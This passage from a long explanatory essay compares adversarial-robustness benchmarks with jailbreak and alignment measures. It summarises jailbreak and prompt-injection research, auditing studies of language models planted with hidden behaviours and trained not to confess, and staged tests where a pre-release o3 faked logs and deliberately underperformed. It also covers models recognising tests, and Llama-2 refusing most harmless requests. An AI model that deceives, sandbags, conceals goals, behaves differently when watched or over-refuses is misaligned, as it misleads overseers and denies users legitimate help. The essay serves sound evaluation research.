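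That is a gain of more than 90 points in 14 months, and the error rate halved more than five times. The robustness record shows no comparable gain by either measure. But the first score comes from the original 50 problems and the last from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A score of 97.6% on 43 problems means one miss, so the exact number of halvings means little.

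### Why the comparison is uneven

Scores on a new capability benchmark usually start near zero, because its designers pick problems that current models fail. Once models solve most of them, researchers move to a harder test. Epoch therefore designed its index to compare models over periods in which single benchmarks saturate. A history assembled from successive benchmarks will nearly always show fast progress, while a history of CIFAR-10 alone would show ordinary accuracy flat since 2020. RobustBench has kept the same images and perturbation budgets, so its series includes the slow years that replacing the benchmark would hide.

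METR's measure avoids saturation differently, by letting the tasks grow longer. A similar robustness measure would fix accuracy at 50% and report the largest perturbation budget at which a network still reaches it. Mądry and colleagues' 2018 network would score slightly under 8/255, and the 2024 record holder somewhat more. This measure could not double indefinitely either, because large enough changes alter what the picture shows.

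The two kinds of test also treat failure differently. METR explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These results gave it a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Under the leaderboard's rule, where one successful attack counts as a failure, only the first third would count as successes. Before METR scores a model, its staff adjust the surrounding software to remove spurious failures, which can raise the result, whereas extra effort by an attacker can only lower robust accuracy.

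Capability research has far more money and staff than robustness research. All 13 models that set a new high on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, which sell access to their models. Six papers held the year-end robustness record over six years, and no company earns much from classifying 32-by-32-pixel photographs. As a result, robust networks are small. *GPipe* trained an ordinary image model with 557 million parameters in 2018, when the robustness record holder had about 46 million. The record holder in 2024 had about 366 million, still fewer than the *GPipe* model.

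More money would probably have narrowed the gap between robustness and capability progress without closing it. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts only about 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with several thousand times the computation behind the current record. FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, went from nearly unsolved to nearly complete in a little over a year. If the scaling law is roughly right, robustness has improved slowly partly because the problem itself is hard.

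### Whether robustness rises with capability

A leaderboard that improves slowly can still be valuable if it measures something that general capability progress does not supply. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of safety benchmarks for this. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

For language models, they first built a general capability score:

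1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. Each model's value on that combination became its capability score. Among the models they list, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model −7.56.
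4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means both rankings put the models in the same order, and −100% means one reverses the other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They count anything below 40% as low. They got similar results when they used the amount of training computation instead of capability scores. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score and tested 63 adversarially trained networks.

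About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to track capability closely. For adversarial robustness, the answer depended on the attack.

| Test | What it does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and inserted sentences aimed at older models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes aimed at newer models | 45.8% |
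| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get round a chat model's refusals | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreak prompts that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| GCG | A string of characters that a gradient method found, added to the prompt | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Gradient attack with a budget of 8/255 | −41.8% |

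The PGD result suggests that resistance to gradient attacks is separate from capability. Ren and colleagues did not test AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its scores, but two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD. ImageNet-A, often called a robustness benchmark, measured almost the same thing as ordinary accuracy. Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests, whose examples stay fixed, are more prone to safetywashing than dynamic ones, which attack the model under test. They think ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct before models improved.

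The explanation fits the image results better than the language ones. The jailbreak prompts were also a fixed collection, made in advance and tried on every model. The relevant difference may be that they test whether a model refuses, which depends heavily on how its developer trained it, while ANLI and AdvGLUE test whether it still understands altered text.

The choice of metric can also determine how closely a safety measure tracks capability. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on 44 ordinary image models. The Brier score had a 98.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a 15.2% correlation. The Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, so more accurate classifiers score well on it whether or not their confidence is well calibrated.

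Some of the robustness correlations are weakly supported because they come from only 26 models. With that many models, a rank correlation has to be about 39% or larger in either direction to differ reliably from zero. Two of the three jailbreak correlations are smaller than that and the third is barely larger, so they are better evidence of no clear relation than of capable models being easier to jailbreak. The −41.8% correlation is better supported because it comes from 63 image models.

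That negative correlation seems inconsistent with the leaderboard, where the most robust models tend to be more accurate. On all four of Bunzel's tests, the ten most robust models have higher average clean accuracy than the full list, for example 77.94% against 73.12% on ImageNet. Both results can be right. Training a network against larger changes usually lowers its clean accuracy and makes it more resistant to a strong attack, and Ren and colleagues tested at twice RobustBench's ImageNet budget. If their 63 networks were trained for different budgets, the collection would show a negative correlation even though better methods and more data raise both scores. The correlation would then reflect developers' choice of training budget, and would be weak evidence of what happens to robustness as models become more capable.

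Restricting the image test to adversarially trained networks made sense, because the one undefended network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has zero accuracy under attack. Ren and colleagues also mention, but do not accept, the argument that scaling up ordinary models will automatically solve adversarial examples. The result from one small network cannot show whether this would happen in much more capable systems.

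A more basic limit is that the study compares models at a single time. It can show that more capable models are not automatically more robust, which makes slow progress unsurprising, but it does not measure how fast robustness or capability improves. Its chat models are also from 2024 or earlier. A later case also suggests that robustness does not automatically improve with capability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety documentation for the two models, which reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led the company to adjust which high-risk requests the models refuse.

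## Robustness beyond the benchmark: other attacks, deployed systems and language models

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet measures resistance to one kind of attacker, who knows the whole model and may change each colour value by up to a small fixed amount. Real attackers choose their own methods, and many of the systems people now want to protect generate text rather than classify images. A higher score means a safer system only if the robustness carries over to those other attacks and systems.

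### Attacks that training left out

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, compared classifiers trained only against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They ran AutoAttack with that limit, then with two limits that none of the models had trained against, an l2 norm of 2 and an l1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes) of 75.

A standard-size ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. An l1 budget of 75, spread evenly, would move each value by about an eighth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker can instead spend the whole budget on turning about 25 pixels from black to white. A model trained only on tiny changes has never been trained on changes like these.

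| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity 4/255 (trained) | l2 2 (not trained) | l1 75 (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.44% | 35.54% | 18.16% | 3.90% |
| ViT-S | 66.62% | 36.56% | 41.40% | 21.82% |
| ViT-B | 73.32% | 50.02% | 52.14% | 33.12% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 56.16% | 47.86% | 23.91% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 75.18% | 56.28% | 49.40% | 23.60% |

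The ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer, ViT-S, come from the same earlier paper and were trained for the same number of epochs. They are one point apart on the benchmark's own test, but the transformer leads by 23 points under l2 attacks and by 18 under l1 attacks. The ConvNeXt-B has the best l-infinity score but the fourth-best l1 score. A ViT-B scores six points lower than the ConvNeXt-B on the benchmark test but almost ten points higher under l1 attacks.

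Some design choices barely affect the benchmark score but matter a great deal against other attacks. The convolutional stem in the table replaces a network's first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few small convolutional layers. In a basic training run of a smaller ConvNeXt, it raised accuracy from 37.1% to 37.6% under l-infinity attacks, from 28.9% to 40.2% under l2 attacks, and from 8.8% to 18.6% under l1 attacks.

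A gain in l-infinity accuracy can also come with losses against other attacks. When Singh and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt without the new stem, adding heavy data augmentation raised its l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its l2 accuracy by 4.3 and its l1 accuracy by 4.0. A developer who looked only at the leaderboard's l-infinity test would have kept the change and missed both losses. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation raised each of the three scores by about five points.

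Gains on the benchmark partly carry over. The larger and better-trained networks in the comparison are usually more robust under all three norms. To improve robustness across norms, a network can be trained against several at once, but Singh and colleagues note that it then scores lower on each norm than a network trained for that norm alone.

Accuracy also falls when an attack exceeds the budget used in training. Singh and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt-B, trained at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, at several l-infinity budgets. It had 75.9% clean accuracy, 56.1% at 4/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Doubling the budget lowered its accuracy more than the l2 attacks did (49.1%) but less than the l1 attacks did (23.3%). Another 25 epochs of training at 8/255 raised its accuracy at that budget only to 33.2%, so most of its robustness there had come from training at 4/255.

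Changes that no norm describes well are harder still. Zimmerli and colleagues overlaid geometric patterns on pictures and also trained three ResNet-50s on images with such patterns. The networks learned to handle new arrangements of the shapes but not new colours. Six people classified 25 patterned pictures per difficulty level, choosing from ten classes, and averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level. The changes were easy to see but rarely hid the object.

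### What attackers do to deployed systems

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation that fits those rules. Researchers have struggled to find such an example for attacks that use a model's gradients to make tiny changes to its inputs.

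Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

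Attackers also rarely face a model on its own. Facebook's spam detector, another of their cases, has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers stop attacks that rely on volume, such as sending many slightly different messages to see which get through. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also responds after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which action triggered it. Making the last model more robust would help only against attackers who get past the layers above it.

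Later work makes similar points. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks that others had described as real-world cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that detect intruders in network traffic. An outsider cannot see such a model's gradients and should not be able to query it, and its input features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them freely. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits in this field, though it also promotes an alternative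 to them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They start from the observation that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is part of a larger system.

This evidence has a gap, however, because the phishing pages came only from cases where the detector was uncertain. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that adversarial examples often make a model confidently wrong, and a page that the detector confidently called safe would not have been in the sample. An incident database likewise contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that nobody can yet prove it.

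Language models could also change the economics of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an adversarial example. Language models have had early success at breaking published defences, which suggests they might lower the cost of that engineering. If they do, the old tricks may no longer be the cheapest.

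The criticism applies most to presenting a RobustBench score as evidence that a product is secure. It applies less to using the leaderboard as a scientific test, because a model that fails when tiny changes are made to its input has a weakness worth understanding even if no criminal exploits it.

### What a certificate tells the person who relies on it

A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including ones that nobody has invented. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates do not yet make models secure and may produce "security theater".

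A robustness certificate gives the distance within which a model's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a horse until the model confidently answers "dog". The model can also issue a certificate for the altered picture, guaranteeing that small further changes will not alter the answer.

Their extreme example is a smoothed classifier that gives the same class a 75% share of the vote on every input. With noise of 0.5, the randomized smoothing formula certifies every image at a radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, this classifier would be right 10% of the time. The failure would be visible in the certified tables, because certified accuracy counts only images whose certified answer matches the true label, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against.

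This objection is weaker if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose nobody can change a picture by more than 0.3, and the picture that arrives has a certificate of 0.34. The original picture must lie inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer, even if an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers who stay within the certified norm and budget, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can guarantee that a real attacker will do so.

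Robustness is hard to guarantee in practice, because an attacker may rotate the picture, which the usual norms do not cover, or use a different norm from the one in the certificate. Under Cullen and colleagues' conversion between norms, an l2 certificate of radius 1.0 on an ImageNet picture does not even cover changing every colour value by one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

Certificates can also help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. That would not stop an attacker who has a copy of the model and can calculate the certificates.

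They answer two objections. The first is that any certified protection is better than none. They agree that it improves security, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other measures. They support this by analogy with privacy technology, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can turn into advertising. The second objection is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, so ease of use can come later. They reply that people without technical training already depend on such systems' developers to explain the limits. Both replies concern how developers describe certificates, and neither disputes the mathematics.

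### A RobustBench for jailbreaks

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) set out to do for jailbreaks what RobustBench had done for altered images. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench, and its leaderboard website uses RobustBench's code.

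| | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | A fixed set of images | 100 harmful requests in ten categories |
| What the attacker may change | Each colour value, up to the budget | The whole prompt, at any length |
| Source of the attacks | A standard set, plus any stronger submission | Whatever attackers submit |
| What counts as a failure | The model gives any wrong label | A judge model calls the reply harmful |
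| Check on ordinary usefulness | Clean accuracy | Refusals of 100 harmless requests on the same topics |

Chao and colleagues standardized the list of requests, the hidden instructions given to each model, the length of the replies and the scoring method, all of which had varied between earlier papers. They also turned off randomness in the models' replies, so the same prompt should get the same answer. Attackers submit the prompts that worked, and the site keeps them so that others can repeat the test.

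RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry, but Chao and colleagues did not standardise the attack because they expected the best attack to differ between defences. They set only a few practical limits. Attackers may not edit the model's system prompt or write the start of its reply, and the benchmark covers only text.

Chao and colleagues also needed a way to judge whether a reply is harmful. Three experts labelled 200 prompts and replies from jailbreak attempts, and agreed about 95% of the time. The team added 100 harmless examples and compared six automatic judges with these labels. A rule that searches for set phrases matched the labels on only 56.0% of the examples. The best judge, the open language model Llama-3-70B, matched them on 90.7%. It misclassified 11.6% of the harmless examples as harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones.

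Llama-3-70B was chosen as the judge over GPT-4 partly because its weights are open. GPT-4 did almost as well, at 90.3%, but could change without notice. The rules forbid submitted attacks and defences from using the judge, to stop people from tailoring their work to it.

A difference of a few points between two models on JailbreakBench means little, because each of its 100 requests counts for one point and the judge disagreed with the experts on more than nine examples in 100. RobustBench can rank networks that are a point or two apart, because a program checks each answer against a fixed label. The JailbreakBench judge seems to handle plain refusals well, since several models received an attack success rate of 0%, so its mistakes are probably concentrated in the doubtful cases.

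The first results show how much a score depends on the attack. Chao and colleagues tested four models with four sets of jailbreak prompts, three from older methods and one from a method that combined manual work with automated search.

| Model | Highest success rate of the three older attacks | Success rate of the fourth attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 90% | 89% |
| Llama-2 | 3% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 93% |
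| GPT-4 | 34% | 78% |

Llama-2 looked almost perfectly robust when tested only against the older attacks. It was also overcautious, refusing more than 60% of the harmless requests, yet it still failed against the fourth attack. Weak attacks had made image defences look strong in the same way before AutoAttack.

Chao and colleagues tested the defences less thoroughly than the models. They took prompts that had worked on an undefended model and, without adapting them to the defence, tried them on the same model with a defence added. With GPT-4, the fourth attack's success rate fell from 78% to 70%, 56% or 10%, depending on the defence. They call this possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and say that it gives only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

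### Why text is harder to score than pictures

In another paper titled *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks against language models is in a worse state than the work on images was, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking image defences.

Failure is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. For images, a limit on the size of the change is meant to keep the original label correct. A language model that should never explain how to build a bomb should not do so after any prompt, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to and there is no natural limit on the size of the change. Some prompts also succeed trivially, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user already has, and there is no agreed rule for which prompts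 should count.

Finding the worst case is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. Colour values are continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient to change an image, and these automatic attacks beat human ones. Text is made of separate pieces that can't be adjusted gradually in this way, and there is no formula for harmfulness that an attack can optimise. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger attacks than the automatic methods did. This also limits adversarial training, because developers can train only against attacks they already know.

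The robustness of language models is also hard to evaluate. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge tends to miss the same harmful replies as the filter. Companies change their models without announcing it, so a result from one month may not be repeatable the next. Researchers who test a commercial system often cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it refused.

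Attackers may also have abilities that image researchers never assumed, such as retraining the model. Some developers try to build open language models that stay safe even after someone retrains them. This threat model would be pointless in image classification, since an attacker who can retrain a classifier can simply train it to be wrong, but it is realistic for language models because a person who wants forbidden information does not mind damaging the model's other abilities.

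Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material such as a web page or an email that a model reads while doing a task for someone else, is a partial exception. Success can be defined precisely, for example as the model sending an email that its user had not asked for, and a program can check it without a judge. But a fair test needs a realistic setting with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build, and the attacker can still use any text.

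Rando and colleagues conclude that defences for language models have no principled foundation comparable to adversarial training or certification. They cite defences that later researchers found to be less robust than the original evaluations had reported. Some defences look for patterns inside the model that precede harmful replies. Similar detectors for adversarial images looked promising until new attacks defeated them, and other researchers have already shown that the detectors for language models do not reliably prevent harmful replies.

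They also consider four opposing views.

- Researchers may simply have moved on from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Rando and colleagues do not really dispute this, but their complaint is about whether anyone can measure progress on them.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a model must never produce certain content and need not work out what a picture shows. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, so "never" is hard to define and to check.
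- Layers of filters and secrecy may reduce the risk enough. They agree that these protect users but warn that secrecy also keeps out the researchers who would find the flaws.
- Newer models may already be harder to attack. They accept that this may be generally true, but say that it reflects better average behaviour, with little improvement in the worst case.

A trend line for robustness depends on whether it tracks average or worst-case performance. RobustBench is designed to report worst-case scores. If most users can no longer jailbreak a model but a skilled attacker still can, an average score would accurately show large progress, while a worst-case score would accurately show none.

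Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrow, formal problems, as image researchers did with norm-bounded attacks. They add that even these problems remain unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer problems if the field cannot make progress on well-defined ones.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

The evidence on scale and robustness is less encouraging for language models than for image models. In their own tests, Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger image models resist unbounded changes better. The language model research they summarise found no such consistent pattern, although larger models are more accurate. For a model of fixed size, extra computation helped the attacker more than the defender. It helped the defender more in larger models than in smaller ones, so the balance may eventually shift towards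 the defender, but this is an extrapolation.

Comparing computation captures only part of the effort an attack takes. JailbreakBench also records how many times an attack queries the model. On Llama-2, one of the older automated methods used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 3% of them. The fourth attack averaged 25 queries and succeeded on 90%. But that average leaves out the queries used to perfect the prompt template and find good starting points, and query counts never include the hours people worked on an attack.

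A 2021 competition shows how misleading this can be. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, with as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first, so ranking by speed would have reversed their order. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

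Research papers seldom record this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort.

The time an expert needs to defeat a safeguard would fill this gap, and it suits language models better than a success rate. Measuring it requires no limit on what the attacker may write. Like METR's time horizon, it is not capped at 100%, so it can keep rising even if every model eventually fails. A rise from minutes to days would be progress because it would put the attack beyond most people, but a worst-case score would stay at zero.

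Hours of expert work are harder to standardise than a perturbation budget, however. The number of hours depends on who the experts are, what they know about the system and which techniques are already public. It can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a better method, much as a RobustBench score falls after a stronger attack. It also measures only the time to the first success, after which anyone can copy the prompt in seconds, even if an expert took a week to find it.

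## What measures of alignment could copy from the robustness record

Here, alignment means that a system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Researchers have many tests for particular failures of alignment, such as deception and flattery, but most are only a few years old. Whether their scores could form a record like RobustBench's depends on whether these tests can have the features that made that record trustworthy.

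### Six conditions for a trustworthy record

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench after several earlier projects had fallen short. DEEPSEC, which compared many attacks and defences, reported a model's average result over several attacks, although a real attacker would use the best one. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 ended on a fixed date, so they recorded only the defences that existed at the time. RobustML, a public collection of defence claims, ran no standard attack and relied on volunteers, who submitted evaluations too rarely. Many researchers also tested new attacks on the same two public models, and some of those attacks may have become tailored to those models.

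These failures, and the record since then, suggest six conditions for a score that stays comparable over the years and that outsiders can correct:

1. Someone writes down what counts as a failure.
2. The correct answer stays correct under attack, as it nearly always does within RobustBench's budgets.
3. The attack is strong, and cheap enough to run on every entry.
4. Bounds exist on both sides, as attacks and proofs provide for image classifiers.
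5. Every model faces the same test items, year after year.
6. The models are public, so that outsiders can attack them again later with better methods.

None of these six conditions is specific to images, so they could also apply to measures of alignment. People can disagree over whether a model failed if nobody writes down the failure condition or if the correct answer can change. A model may score high only because the attack is weak. If the test items change or the models disappear, nobody can compare a new score with an old one or correct a mistake. A measure of alignment that met all six conditions should expose false gains, as RobustBench did with MeanSparse, and its real gains should add up over time. The part of this argument most open to doubt is whether measures of alignment can meet them.

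### Three measures of alignment

A staged test puts a model in an invented situation where it could gain by deceiving, and counts how often it does. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports results for the company's reasoning model o3 on tests from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In one test, Log Falsification, the model records values that exceed a required limit and can avoid a penalty by faking the log. Late in its capabilities training, before any safety training, o3 misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the released version.

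Another test measures how often a model underperforms on purpose after learning that a high score on a set of questions will have an unwelcome result, such as losing some of its abilities. That rate moved the other way, rising from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

A second kind of measure tests whether an auditor can find a flaw planted in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of Llama 3.3, an open language model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, either by showing them only discreet replies or by also penalising confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination.

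The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and submitted ten guesses, and a separate model judged whether any guess was right. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools, in which another model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue.

The last measure deals with supervision. People may one day have to train systems that are more capable than they are, so Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

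1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. They train a large model on the labels that the weak supervisor produces.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that weak supervision achieves:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

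If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, a score of 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses this score to compare people with AI agents on a task where models predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

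### How far the measures meet the conditions

| Condition | Deception in staged tests | Finding a planted behaviour | Performance under weak supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written failure condition | Yes, for each scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Answer stays correct | Sometimes a matter of judgement | Mostly | Yes |
| Strong, cheap attack | No standard attack | Cheap but unreliable | Involves no attacker |
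| Bounds on both sides | No | No | No |
| Fixed test items | Yes, but models may recognise them | Yes | Yes, but agents exploited them |
| Public models | Not for commercial models | Yes | Yes |

The measures do best on the written failure condition because they test something narrower than alignment. A faked log entry is much easier to define than "what developers and users intend". In Log Falsification, the developer's instructions push the model hard towards a goal, so counting a faked entry as a failure still depends on a judgement that honesty should take priority. In *AuditBench*, the correct answers are known because the team planted quirks in Llama 3.3, but the model also kept the quirks it already had, so an auditor can report a real flaw and get no credit.

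The planted-behaviour results show that auditing is still far from having an equivalent of AutoAttack. Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the target. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder anti-confession method, but in only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the stricter method. On the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than plain chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real hidden goal would arise.

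Detection rates like these limit how much a developer can learn from a clean audit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model hides a bad behaviour, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 58.0% of planted behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 30%. If it finds 22.2%, the chance is still about 44%. A more capable investigator would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, and anyone can test this because the team released all 56 models. People are harder to use for such tests. In an earlier audit, three out of four human teams found a hidden objective, but they could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

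None of these alignment measures has a counterpart to the certified tables. A staged test resembles an attack because one deceptive act refutes the claim that a model never deceives, while a test that finds no deception proves little. Weak supervision has a ceiling, but it is only the score of another trained model, and computing it takes correct labels, which people would lack if they were supervising a system that knew more than they did. The score also cannot simply be carried over to that case, since *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of performance recovered falls steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widens.

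Fixed test items are a bigger risk in language model evaluations than they were in RobustBench. RobustBench's test images are public, but AutoAttack builds new adversarial versions of them for each network, so a developer gains little from seeing the versions built for earlier networks. A staged scenario in an alignment test is usually the same for every model, and descriptions of it can end up in the next model's training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that knowledge of evaluations picked up in training can make models act more safely, even when they never mention a test.

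Commercial models do not meet the last condition. Outsiders cannot rerun the test behind the 95.2% result, because it comes from a version of o3 that OpenAI never released. RobustBench could correct a score years later because the network was still available to download.

### When a model can tell that it is a test

The largest difference between the two fields is that a language model may recognise a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it. Nothing in a CIFAR-10 photograph shows that the answer is being scored, but text prompts often contain clues. In an early example, Claude 3 Opus suggested during a retrieval task that a sentence had been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

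This weakens the comparison with attacks on images. A weak attack can only make a classifier look more robust than it is, so the direction of the error is known. But a model that recognises a staged test may behave well because it expects to be watched, or badly because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real. The measured rate of deception could then be too low or too high, so it is not a bound on the true rate.

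OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported in September 2025 that, during training, o3 increasingly remarked in its written reasoning that it was probably in an alignment test. The share of such remarks on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over one stretch of capabilities training, which contained no alignment scenarios and came before any safety training. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

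The rise did not make o3 behave better at that stage, since its rate of misbehaviour stayed high or increased. In the released model, however, OpenAI found that such remarks did affect how often it misbehaved. OpenAI also tracked what it calls metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about how a situation is graded or monitored, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% at release, as misbehaviour almost disappeared. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell which, so even the most impressive improvement in its results is ambiguous.

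*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests when asked directly. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Size may explain part of the trend in the Anthropic series, which runs from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the large Claude Opus 4.6.

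The answers depended on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 almost never identified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when asked about the likely motive for the exchange, but nearly always did when asked where the exchange came from. A fixed set of questions could therefore understate what a model can recognise, so Li and colleagues chose the most revealing questions for each model. They regard the result as an upper limit on how often a model would notice a test unprompted, assuming it answers honestly, but nobody has tested whether it does.

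Recognising a test on request does not establish that a model acts on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and the evidence on the last of these is mixed:

- Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted models' internal signals for test awareness and changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.
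- Other studies linked spontaneous remarks about being tested with more refusals and inflated safety scores.
- Knecht and colleagues inserted such remarks into the reasoning of open models, or deleted them, and found at most small effects on the answers.

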